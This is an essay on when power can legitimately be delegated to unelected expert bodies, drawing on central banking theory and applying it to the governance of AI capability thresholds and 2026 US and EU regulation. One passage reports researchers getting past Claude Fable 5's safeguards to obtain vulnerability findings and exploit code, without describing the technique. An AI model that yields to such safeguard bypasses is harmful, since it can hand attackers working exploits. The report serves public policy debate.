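# Principles for Legitimate Delegation of Power to Unelected Expert Bodies, and Their Application to AI Capability Lines

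## Independent agencies and the question of their legitimacy

Democracies leave some decisions to officials whom voters did not choose and elected politicians cannot easily dismiss. Central bankers, who set interest rates, are the best-known case, and many countries also have independent regulators for finance, broadcasting or energy. Political theorists, economists and former central bankers have tried to work out when such power is legitimate. Their answers bear on the newer question of whether a public body of experts should decide which artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities are too dangerous to build, or to release without restrictions.

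### The Bank of England after the Brexit vote

The United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union in June 2016. The pound fell, which made imports more expensive and pushed inflation up, while the outlook for growth worsened. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, whose job is to keep inflation at 2% a year, had to decide how to respond. The Bank's *Transcript of the Monetary Policy Committee Meeting on Monday 01 August 2016* lists nine members, none of them a politician, and a Treasury representative who attended but was not a member.

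The committee said openly that it was accepting a spell of above-target inflation to support the economy. Higher interest rates would have held inflation down by reducing spending, but this would also have reduced output and jobs. On 4 August the Bank of England (2016) announced a cut in its main rate from 0.5% to 0.25%, cheap funding for commercial banks, and purchases of up to £10 billion of corporate bonds and a further £60 billion of government bonds. All nine members voted for the rate cut, though only six wanted more government bonds. By November, the Bank of England's *Inflation Report Press Conference* forecast that inflation would rise from 1% to around 2¾% in mid-2018.

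Mark Carney, then the Bank's governor, later estimated in his 2017 speech *Lambda* that without the stimulus, inflation would probably have been near its target two years on, but output would have been about 1½% below what the economy could produce, with around a quarter of a million jobs lost. City AM, a London newspaper, reported in 2017 that leading Brexit supporters attacked the claim. The estimate is the Bank's own, and nobody can check it directly because the Bank did provide the stimulus. The political philosopher van 't Klooster, in *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy*, attaches the same number to raising rates, but Carney's estimate was for doing nothing, and raising rates would presumably have led to even more job losses.

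Carney's speech takes its title from the Greek letter in a formula that economists use for this kind of choice. In each period the policymaker tries to keep down a loss:

Loss = (π − π*)² + λ(y − y*)²

Here π is inflation and π* its target, y is output and y* the output the economy can sustain, and λ (lambda) is the weight on output relative to inflation. Suppose that each extra point of output adds κ points to inflation. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero then gives the best available compromise:

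π − π* = −(λ/κ)(y − y*)

If λ is zero, the policymaker holds inflation at its target whatever that does to employment. Carney reckoned that withholding the stimulus would have amounted to this. He inferred a λ of about ¼ from the committee's behaviour after the 2008 financial crisis, assuming a κ of ½. The ratio of λ to κ is then about ½, so the committee accepted half a percentage point of extra inflation for each percentage point by which output fell short of potential.

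The elected government had set the committee's inflation target, π*, but had not given it a number for λ, the relative weight of its two aims. The government's instructions tell the committee to balance the two aims in such cases and explain how it did so. Carney maintained that these instructions still frame the choice, and that members have mostly disagreed about how the economy works and seldom about what to aim for. That may well be an accurate description of the minutes, but it still leaves nine unelected people to weigh higher prices for everyone against unemployment for some.

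### Degrees of independence

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, has made the fullest attempt to say when independent agencies are acceptable. *Unelected Power* (Tucker 2018), a lecture that shares its title with his book of the same year, defines an independent agency as one insulated from the day-to-day politics of both the elected executive and the legislature. Such an agency controls its policy instruments, its policymakers have job security, and the legislature does not vote on its budget every year. Agencies that lack one or more of these features fall into other classes.

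| Type of agency | Who controls the instruments | Who controls the jobs | Who controls the budget | Tucker's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | The agency, under day-to-day pressure from the elected executive | The elected executive | The legislature, every year | US Environmental Protection Agency |
| Semi-independent | The agency | The executive appoints, but cannot dismiss at will | The legislature, every year | US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
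| Independent | The agency | Policymakers have security of tenure | The agency, or the legislature at longer intervals | US Federal Reserve; UK Financial Conduct Authority |

The examples date from 2018, and any change in a president's power to dismiss commissioners can change an agency's place in the table. Americans also use "independent agency" more loosely, for any body whose heads the president cannot dismiss at will. Tucker (2020), in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*, complains that this usage groups the SEC with the Federal Reserve, although Congress controls the SEC's funding each year and has no such control over the Federal Reserve's. A commission that needs its funding renewed each year has reason to consider what appropriators think of its rules.

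Independence in this sense depends on an agency's legal design, so an agency can be highly independent even when it should not be. Tucker considers the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau an example. It draws its funds from the central bank and so is not subject to the annual budget process.

### Choosing the goal and choosing the means

Insulating officials leaves open what they get to decide. *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be* (Debelle and Fischer, 1994) drew the distinction that most later writers use. A central bank has *goal independence* when it can set the final aims of policy, for instance by deciding that stable output matters more than stable prices. It has *instrument independence* when it can choose the means of reaching an aim. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand, whose aims were set by a contract with the government, had only instrument independence. A bank ordered to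 make the money supply grow at a fixed rate would have neither, since its remaining work would be almost entirely technical. The paper concluded that central banks should choose their instruments but not their goals.

Central bankers commonly describe their position in these terms, but few of them fit the description well. Japanese law gives the central bank the goal of "price stability" but lets the bank define it. The US Federal Reserve has a statutory duty to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, with no guidance for when these conflict, and it chose its 2% inflation target itself. As van 't Klooster (2025) points out in *Central Banks*, the Bank of England is the only major central bank that receives a specific target from the finance ministry. It is therefore about as close to pure instrument independence as a large central bank comes, but even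 there the events of 2016 depended on a weight that the target did not specify, so the distinction is better treated as a matter of degree.

### Two senses of legitimacy

Whether officials ought to hold such power is a question about legitimacy, which has two meanings. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, so that citizens have good reason to accept even the decisions they dislike. It is legitimate in the empirical sense if people believe it has this right. Surveys can measure that belief but cannot establish whether it is correct. An institution can have one kind of legitimacy without the other. A regulator with a sound mandate may lose the public's trust after a scandal, and the public may approve when a popular central banker exceeds the bank's legal authority.

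Tucker connects the normative and empirical sides of legitimacy. He makes the normative demand that an institution's design fit a society's deepest political values, which for constitutional democracies include democracy, the separation of powers and the rule of law. His reason is partly empirical. Every public body fails badly at some point, and if people accepted it only for its good results, they have no other reason to accept it when the results turn bad.

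One merit of representative democracy, Tucker writes in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, is that it separates citizens' feelings about the government of the day from their feelings about the system of government. Voters can remove a government that fails and keep their faith in elections and parliaments. But they cannot vote out the officials of a central bank or regulator that fails, and Tucker fears that they will slowly come to resent the system itself.

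One reply is that voters have an indirect remedy, because they elect the legislature, which can rewrite an agency's mandate or abolish it. Tucker relies on this point, describing an independent central bank as existing at the legislature's pleasure. But the remedy is slow, particularly in the United States, where laws are hard to pass and hard to repeal.

The economist Diane Coyle raised a different doubt in a review of Tucker's book. Opinion polls rank politicians among the people the public trusts least, so she questioned whether handing decisions back to them would restore confidence. In ProMarket, the economist Luigi Zingales replied that voters can at least replace politicians they distrust, and that people lose trust in the whole system when unelected officials settle controversial questions. Zingales offers no data for this prediction about public opinion. Coyle's polls do not refute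 it, because they measure trust in politicians as a group, while Tucker's worry is about trust in the system.

### Tucker's checklist

Tucker's answer to the puzzle is a set of "principles for delegation", which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints from the book. Seven criteria govern whether to delegate at all. Elected politicians should entrust a field of policy to an independent agency only after wide public debate, and only if:

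1. they can specify the goal;
2. society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost;
3. government has trouble making a credible commitment to a settled policy, that is, a promise that people will believe;
4. there is good reason to expect the policy instruments to work, and a community of experts exists outside the agency;
5. the agency will not have to make big choices about distribution or society's values, or choices that materially shift political power;
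6. the legislature is able to oversee the agency's conduct and, separately, to judge whether the whole arrangement is working;
7. society can give officials the kind of esteem that ties them to the goal.

Five design precepts then govern how to delegate:

1. *Purposes and powers.* Legislators state the agency's purpose, objectives, powers and boundaries. Outsiders must be able to monitor the objective, and if there are several, legislators rank them, so that a lower one counts only when the agency has met those above it.
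2. *Procedures.* The law says who exercises the power and how. Tucker wants a committee whose members have one vote each and serve long, staggered terms, and an appointment process that no single politician controls.
3. *Operating principles.* The agency publishes the principles by which it will use its discretion.
4. *Transparency and accountability.* The agency releases enough for elected representatives to monitor its conduct and to debate the design of the regime.
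5. *Emergencies.* The law settles in advance what happens when a disaster takes the agency to the edge of its powers, and how democratic control works then.

Tucker also sets rules for agencies with more than one mission, and urges officials with secure jobs to stay out of public arguments outside their remit.

The third criterion provides most of the argument for insulating agencies from politics. Expertise alone does not justify insulation, because experts can advise a minister who then decides. The other criteria mainly limit when the argument applies. Tucker's "only if" makes each of the seven criteria necessary. Money and Banking treats them as sufficient too, and the lecture leans that way, since it describes keeping a suitable task under political control as a lost opportunity for public welfare. According to the lecture, an existing agency's legitimacy problem can be fixed if reform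 would allow it to meet the principles, but a task that itself cannot meet them has to be returned to politicians.

Tucker offers these principles as a political norm that legislators would feel some embarrassment at breaching, and he hopes judges might come to respect it too. The principles are not law. US courts let Congress delegate power as long as the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and they have accepted phrases as loose as the public "convenience, interest, or necessity". An agency can therefore be lawful and still fail half of Tucker's principles.

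Other scholars dispute parts of it, especially the fifth criterion. *Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy* (2019) argues that monetary policy has large distributional effects, so applying the criterion strictly would mean abolishing central bank independence, which the paper considers undesirable. Tucker can partly answer this, because the criterion forbids *big* distributional choices, not every decision with distributional effects. But the answer then depends on what counts as big, and the 2016 decision, which involved a quarter of a million jobs, is hard to call small. Tucker concedes that there is no neat line between politics and administration, and that only politics can settle where the line falls.

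Van 't Klooster would drop the prohibition and let a democratic government delegate political choices if it can justify doing so by weighing the control it loses against the better policy it gets. Morris, in *Central Bank Independence*, also sees value in some autonomy but wants elected governments to keep ultimate control. *Inductive Risk and the Legitimacy of Nonmajoritarian Institutions* replaces the yes-or-no test with a sliding scale, in which an institution needs more democratic input on values to be legitimate as the inductive risk in its work increases. Inductive risk is the risk that wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence will hurt people.

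### Capability lines

A capability line, which AI developers usually call a capability threshold, is a level of AI ability that triggers a duty, a restriction or a halt once a system reaches it. For example, a government might bar companies from releasing a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon until the model's safeguards have passed an outside test.

Whoever draws such a line decides what companies may build and sell, which users go without a useful tool, and how much danger everyone else lives with. The evidence about a new system is usually incomplete, so they must also weigh the mistake of holding back a harmless system against the mistake of releasing a harmful one. The weight they give the second mistake relative to the first corresponds to λ in the Bank's formula. More thorough testing can make both mistakes less likely, but it can't determine how much worse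 one is than the other.

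## Which power over AI capability lines is delegated, and to whom

A regulator that "sets limits" on AI could be exercising any of five powers, and current laws and proposals differ mainly in who holds each power.

1. *Measuring* what a model can do, for example by testing how many more novices complete a laboratory procedure when the model helps them.
2. *Setting the risk tolerance*: deciding how likely and how severe a harm society will accept for the sake of the model's benefits.
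3. *Drawing the line*: choosing the test result above which a duty or restriction applies, or a rough substitute such as the amount of computing used in training.
4. *Declaring the line crossed* by a particular model.
5. *Ordering the consequence*, such as stronger safeguards, a delayed release or a withdrawal.

Some invented numbers show how these connect. Suppose a legislature will accept at most a 1-in-10,000 chance per year that a model's release leads to a mass-casualty biological attack. Experts estimate that 50 people a year would attempt one, and that a novice who can complete a certain laboratory test has a 1-in-50,000 chance of going on to succeed. If the model raises the share of novices who complete the test by s, the added risk per year is about

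50 × s × 1/50,000 = s/1,000

This stays within the tolerance as long as s is no more than 0.1, so the line belongs at an increase of ten percentage points. If the legislature had accepted a risk of 1 in 1,000, the same scientific estimates would have led to no line, because even a model that got every novice through the test would be acceptable. But experts who control only the line can also move it a long way. If they revise the 1-in-50,000 estimate to 1 in 5,000, the line drops to one percentage point, and there is no record of attacks to check their estimate against. And if testers find an increase of eight points, give or take six, someone still has to decide whether "probably below ten" is good enough.

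Different people can hold these powers. In British monetary policy, a statistics office measures inflation, the government sets the target, and the Bank of England's committee sets the interest rate.

In general, powers further down the list need more justification. If a tester publishes a wrong result, other testers can contradict it, and nobody has to obey any of them. An official who orders a model off the market takes it away from all its users at once. Setting the risk tolerance is an exception. It comes early in the work and binds nobody until someone turns it into a line, but it involves the largest value judgment of the five. Under Tucker's fifth criterion, independent agencies should not make big choices about society's values, so unelected experts have a weaker claim to this power than to the other four.

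### Who holds the powers now

In late 2026, the companies that build the models still hold most of these powers.

| Arrangement | Measuring | Risk tolerance | Drawing the line | Declaring it crossed | Ordering the consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own frameworks | Developer, sometimes with outside testers | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| EU AI Act | Developer; the European Commission can also test | Developer, subject to the Commission's review | EU legislature; the Commission can amend it | Developer notifies; the Commission can designate | Commission |
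| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Developer | Developer | Legislature for computing; developer for capabilities | Developer | State authorities, through fines |
| UK AI Security Institute; US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The institute, with the developer's cooperation | None | None | None | None |

The leading developers publish frameworks listing the capabilities that worry them and what they will do when a model reaches a given level. In a purely voluntary framework, the same company tests the model, decides how much risk is acceptable and bears the cost of any delay.

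The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, the power to change, apply and enforce a capability line. Voters do not directly elect the Commission's members. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks, though it can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below this threshold, including after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. It can change the threshold, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments can object or revoke the delegation. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could from August 2026 also fine these developers and have a model restricted or recalled.

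Under California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), elected legislators must pass a new law to change the definitions that determine which models are covered. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions each year, with a first report due by January 2027, but it can only recommend changes. New York's RAISE Act places similar duties on developers, overseen by an office in the state's financial regulator. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares these laws with the EU's and with companies' voluntary frameworks, found continuing disagreement over key definitions and scope.

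The figures of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ determine which models the law covers and are not estimates of when a model becomes too dangerous. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the capability thresholds they use and to follow their own frameworks, but it lets them choose the thresholds. None of the three laws specifies a numerical level of tolerable risk. A legislature can therefore keep tight control of the threshold in the statute while companies set the more important capability thresholds in their own documents.

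The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test models but cannot veto their release. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) opposed making the British institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, a regulator, arguing that this would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. That is a good argument while testers depend on companies' goodwill, since a developer that fears a ban can withhold its model. It would be weaker if the law made access compulsory.

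In 2026 the United States created a voluntary framework for the most capable models instead of passing such a law. President Trump established it by executive order on 2 June, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reported that the order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before its release. CAISI has little money for this work. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) put its budget at $15 million, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that it would need $84 million a year to carry out the administration's AI plan.

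### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, no US body had a standing power to block the release of a dangerous model, but the government still forced one offline. On 9 June the developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the company received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

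Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. It also argues that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

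Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the finding look minor. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that the administration's stated reason was a fear that hostile actors could get past the models' safeguards. That fear may have been reasonable even if the finding was weak evidence for it.

Talks led the government to let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organizations on 26 June and to lift the controls on both models on 30 June. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. It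 had also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work alongside its evaluators, and computing power for its research.

Amazon's researchers supplied the measurement that prompted this, and the Commerce Department then declared the model too dangerous and ordered the consequence in a single letter. Nobody published a risk tolerance or a capability line, so other developers couldn't tell whether their next model would be acceptable. OpenAI soon faced the same problem. It made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it, according to a Bloomberg report republished by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Both companies called the government's demands excessive.

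The people who gave the order worked for an elected president, so by one democratic test the decision was more legitimate than a ruling by an independent agency would have been. The government also acted within three days of the release, which few statutory procedures could match. But the process lacked the rule of law, one of the values that Tucker's account of legitimacy depends on. There was no general rule known in advance, and the company got no specific reasons with the order. Anthropic itself supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but wants a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

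### The American proposals of 2026

The two companies had already published competing plans for a permanent arrangement, and a third model gained support after the standoff. The table shows the main options. For the third model, it uses the most detailed version, by the lawyer Mark Thomas.

| Proposal | Measuring | Risk tolerance | Drawing the line | Declaring it crossed | Ordering the consequence |
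|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | CAISI, before every major release | Developer | Policymakers decide which models need testing; developer decides what is safe to release | CAISI reports its findings | Developer |
| Anthropic, June | Developer and an independent evaluator | Undefined ("significant risk") | Legislature and an agency decide who is covered | Developer's assessment or the evaluator's | Agency, perhaps only through a court |
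| Industry body modelled on FINRA, July | The industry body | The body's rules, which a public agency approves | The body for safety rules; the agency for who is covered | The body, with appeals to the agency and courts | The body; the agency in major cases |

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would make testing by CAISI compulsory for the most capable models once CAISI has enough staff and expertise. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would make the final decision but would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

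The plan avoids giving one government office control over what the public may use. Because CAISI would mostly measure and advise, it would need less democratic justification than a body with a veto. But the remaining powers would stay with the developer, which has no public mandate. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own statement that companies acting alone should not determine the rules.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the policy analyst Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) reviewed the plan provision by provision. Khan argued that an evaluator that cannot withhold permission is not really a gate, and that the deadline rule, which grants permission automatically when CAISI runs late, makes testing weakest when CAISI is busiest. Publicity and lawsuits would still put pressure on developers, but neither can undo a catastrophe. Khan suggested giving CAISI a time-limited extension instead.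 Because CAISI's budget is so small, late evaluations could be common, so this apparently minor rule might determine how effective the testing requirement is.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that regulators should treat the most capable models like aircraft and block or reverse the release of any that fail safety tests. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described the company's proposals as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. The proposals came out two days before the government took Fable 5 offline.

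The accompanying framework from Anthropic (2026) is more cautious than the comparison with aircraft implies. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review these criteria at least annually. Under one of several options for the blocking power, the agency could act if a developer had not published the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if the developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Optional safeguards would stop the agency from acting on its own view of the risk and require it to go to court for any remedy.

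With both safeguards in place, the agency would have much less power than an aviation regulator. An evaluator, possibly a private organization, could declare a model too dangerous, and a judge would decide what to do about it. The framework does not define "significant", so evaluators would also set the risk tolerance, one case at a time. The safeguards would protect developers from an overreaching agency partly by moving a political judgment to people even less accountable to voters.

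The third model is a self-regulatory organization, a private industry body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's supervision. The usual example is FINRA, which does this for US securities brokers under the SEC. Google adopted the idea in June, and Demis Hassabis, head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, published his own version on 14 July. Under the plan, which Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later a condition of selling in the United States. Days afterwards, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar body that would report to the SEC.

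These proposals left open who would enforce the rules and what would happen if a developer contested a finding. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes that the industry body write the safety rules, but none would take effect until a public agency approved it. The agency alone would decide which companies are covered, because established firms have an interest in setting that boundary to suit themselves. Thomas prefers a private body partly because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so a public regulator would no longer be insulated from politics.

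Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work further, with separate institutions for defining "safe", building the testing tools and evaluating the models. Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, doubts that an industry body should be at the centre of the system. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (2026), he argued that such bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. The administration drafted an executive order to create an industry body, but the effort stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

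In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) asked Congress for more than Anthropic had in June. Besides compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, the plan would place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and someone would have to decide what counts as "much stronger". These powers would apply before the public had seen a model, when outsiders have the least evidence to judge whether officials are using the powers well.

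Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Amodei's proposals had already met opposition in August, when Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, had again called Amodei's strategy "regulatory capture", meaning that a company bends regulation to its own advantage. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that Sacks had also warned that restricting access to the best American models could undercut the country's AI strategy. The restrictions in question then included some that Anthropic opposed.

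One version of the charge concerns the cost of compliance. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that the largest developers already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification requires, while startups do not. Anthropic's June thresholds largely meet this objection by exempting companies with modest revenue and research spending. They do less to limit companies' influence over the tests. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop some of its methods with the companies and use measurements they supply. Khan argues that whoever defines such a benchmark defines what counts as dangerous. If so, even a body that only measures needs rules about who writes its tests.

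## Whether to delegate at all: expertise, commitment and the democratic objection

People who want to take a decision away from elected politicians usually argue either that experts know more about the subject or that experts are more likely to keep a promise that politicians will be tempted to break. Either argument has to outweigh the objection that citizens no longer govern themselves if they can neither remove nor overrule the people in charge.

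### Expertise

The need for expertise does not by itself justify insulation, as Tucker argues in The Regulatory Review, because ministers can take published advice and then decide. In Britain in the mid-1990s, for example, the chancellor set interest rates after monthly meetings with the governor of the Bank of England, and the published minutes showed when the two disagreed.

The usual reply is that politicians ignore advice or bend it. The economist Alan Blinder served on President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers and then as vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. In *Is Government Too Political?* (1997), he recalls that White House discussions might begin with a policy's merits but soon turned to interest groups, committee chairs and the "message". At the Federal Reserve, disagreements were almost entirely about economic, social or legal merits. Blinder attributes the difference to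 the conditions in which the two groups worked, not to greater intelligence or virtue at the central bank. Blinder (2024) describes economists and politicians as coming from different civilizations, with different time horizons and standards of success.

This is one former central banker's testimony, and it doesn't quite defeat Tucker's point. A politician who rejects published advice for electoral reasons has at least done so openly, and voters may share the politician's priorities.

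A better reply is that experts often cannot convey what they know neutrally. Van 't Klooster mentions this difficulty among the traditional arguments for central bank independence. In the earlier example, the capability line is at ten percentage points, and testers find that a model raises novices' success rate by eight points, give or take six. If six is the standard deviation of a bell-shaped error, and the testers had no prior view, there is about a 37% chance that the true figure is above the line. An adviser could tell the minister that the model is probably below the line, or that there is more than a one-in-three chance it is above. Both statements are accurate, but a minister with ten minutes to spare might well act differently on each.

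This reply also strengthens the case against delegation. If experts can't separate the evidence from a judgment about which mistake would be worse, giving them the decision gives them that judgment too. Expertise is a good reason to have experts measure what a model can do and to make it hard for ministers to suppress the results, but it is a much weaker reason to let the same experts decide what happens next.

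### Why governments break good promises

The argument from commitment applies even when politicians are well informed. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates it with a flood plain. Society would prefer that nobody build houses there, and nobody would if they were sure that the government would never pay for dams and levees. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the best policy. People foresee this, so they build, and the government then pays for the levees. The government chooses the best available action at every stage, yet society ends up worse off than if nobody had built there.

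Economists call this time inconsistency. The policy that is best to announce today is no longer the best one when the time comes to carry it out. The problem arises even when nothing unexpected happens in between, and officials understand the economy perfectly and want exactly what the public wants.

In monetary policy, the part of the houses is played by wages. Employers and workers agree on pay in advance, according to the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than that, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, firms hire more people and output rises. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put the policymaker's temptation into a simple formula. With an inflation target of 2%, it becomes:

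Loss = ½(π − 2)² − λ(π − πᵉ)

π is actual inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. The first term is the loss from missing the target, and the second is the benefit of the extra output from surprise inflation. As in Carney's formula, λ measures how much the policymaker cares about output, but here it is the value of one percentage point of surprise inflation.

By the time the policymaker acts, expectations are fixed. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to π to zero gives

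(π − 2) − λ = 0, so π = 2 + λ

If λ is 3, the policymaker chooses 5% inflation. Expected inflation does not appear in the solution, so 5% is the best choice whatever people expect. People can work this out too, so they expect 5% and set wages to match. Inflation then surprises no one and produces no extra output, and society is left with a loss of ½ × 3² = 4.5. Economists call the three unnecessary percentage points of inflation the inflation bias. If the policymaker could make a binding promise of 2%, the loss would be zero.

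| Inflation people expect | Inflation the policymaker delivers | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0 |
| 2% | 5% | −4.5 |
| 5% | 5% | 4.5 |
| 5% | 2% | 9 |

Whatever inflation people expect, delivering 5% rather than 2% lowers the policymaker's loss by 4.5. Even a well-intentioned policymaker who delivers 2% when the public expects 5% causes a recession, because pay has already risen too much and firms cut jobs.

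Policymakers with good motives face this temptation too. Barro and Gordon point out that taxes and unemployment benefits can hold employment below the level society would like, so raising it through surprise inflation does some good. Surprise inflation also reduces the real value of government debt. The US public debt was about $1 trillion in 1981, so each unexpected percentage point of inflation saved the government about $10 billion.

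### Reputation and conservative central bankers

A government that sets policy year after year has some reason to keep its word even without a binding rule. In one version of Barro and Gordon's model, a policymaker who cheats loses the public's trust for one period, during which people expect 5%. The lowest inflation rate that this threat can sustain is

π = 2 + λ(1 − q)/(1 + q)

where q is the weight the policymaker puts on next period relative to this one. With λ still at 3, a patient policymaker with a q of 0.9 can credibly promise about 2.2%. One who cares half as much about the next period as about this one can promise no better than 3%. A government facing an election soon may have a low q, and this is the most direct argument for giving the job to someone who will still hold it after the vote.

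Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. If the banker puts three times the normal weight on missing the target, the first-order condition becomes 3(π − 2) = 3. The banker then chooses 3% inflation, people expect 3%, and society's loss falls from 4.5 to 0.5.

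In this simplified model, a banker who cared only about inflation would do better still, since inflation gets closer to 2% as the weight on inflation rises. But real economies also suffer shocks, such as a jump in oil prices that raises inflation and cuts output at the same time. Such a banker would respond too harshly to these shocks and let employment swing more than it should. Rogoff therefore found that the ideal weight is larger than society's own but not infinite.

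*Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* proposes avoiding this trade-off by giving the bank society's preferences but a lower inflation target. In the example the bias is three points, so the government would set a target of −1%, and the bank would still give in to the temptation to inflate and deliver 2%. This avoids the extra swings in employment as long as today's unemployment doesn't carry over into later periods. The law would be awkward to explain to voters, though, because the legislature would be announcing a target it wanted the bank to miss.

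According to Tucker, all of these solutions explain why society would gain if officials kept to a policy, but not why officials would keep to it. Tucker's own answer is that officials will stick to the mandate if they value the esteem of the public and their peers more than popularity, their next job or their own idea of the public good. This can only work if outsiders know what the officials promised, so a vague objective defeats the purpose of insulating them.

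### What officials and politicians work for

Tucker takes the idea of esteem partly from a model of how the two kinds of policymaker respond to incentives. In Alesina and Tabellini's *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), the result of a policy is the sum of the policymaker's ability and effort:

y = θ + a

Ability, θ, is random with standard deviation σ, and effort, a, is costly. Nobody can observe either separately, and policymakers choose their effort before they know their own ability. Top officials want observers to think highly of their ability, for the sake of their careers or their pride. Politicians want to be re-elected, and voters re-elect them if the result is at least as good as they would expect from an average replacement.

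Officials therefore gain from every improvement in the result, while politicians gain only if it carries them over the threshold. When policymakers differ widely in ability, the ability a politician happens to have mostly decides whether they clear the threshold, and a little more effort hardly changes the odds. An official's reward for extra effort doesn't fall in this way. As a result, officials tend to do better at difficult technical tasks, where ability varies a lot and matters more than effort, and politicians tend to do better at simpler tasks that depend mainly on effort.

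Monitoring is rarely perfect, so Alesina and Tabellini add random noise to the result, with standard deviation s. In equilibrium, the reward for one more unit of effort is

- σ²/(σ² + s²) for the official;
- 1/√(2π(σ² + s²)) for the politician, where π is now the number 3.14 and not inflation.

The following values use a σ of 1 and Alesina and Tabellini's simplifying assumption that a reputation for talent and a term in office have the same basic value.

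| Noise in the result (s) | Official's reward for effort | Politician's reward for effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Noise weakens both incentives, and Alesina and Tabellini conclude that poor monitoring gives no general reason to prefer either kind of policymaker. But with these values, the official's advantage disappears once the noise is heavy. How much noise this takes depends on the assumed values, though in these formulas the official's incentive always falls faster as the noise becomes large.

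This matters for a body that sets capability lines, because even a decade without a catastrophe would be little evidence that the regulator had drawn the line well rather than been lucky. Professional peers could reduce the noise by judging something other than the final outcome, such as the quality of the tests. The model allows for this, since Alesina and Tabellini note that peers can evaluate technical work better than voters can. Without that kind of scrutiny, an insulated AI regulator might have little incentive to do the job well.

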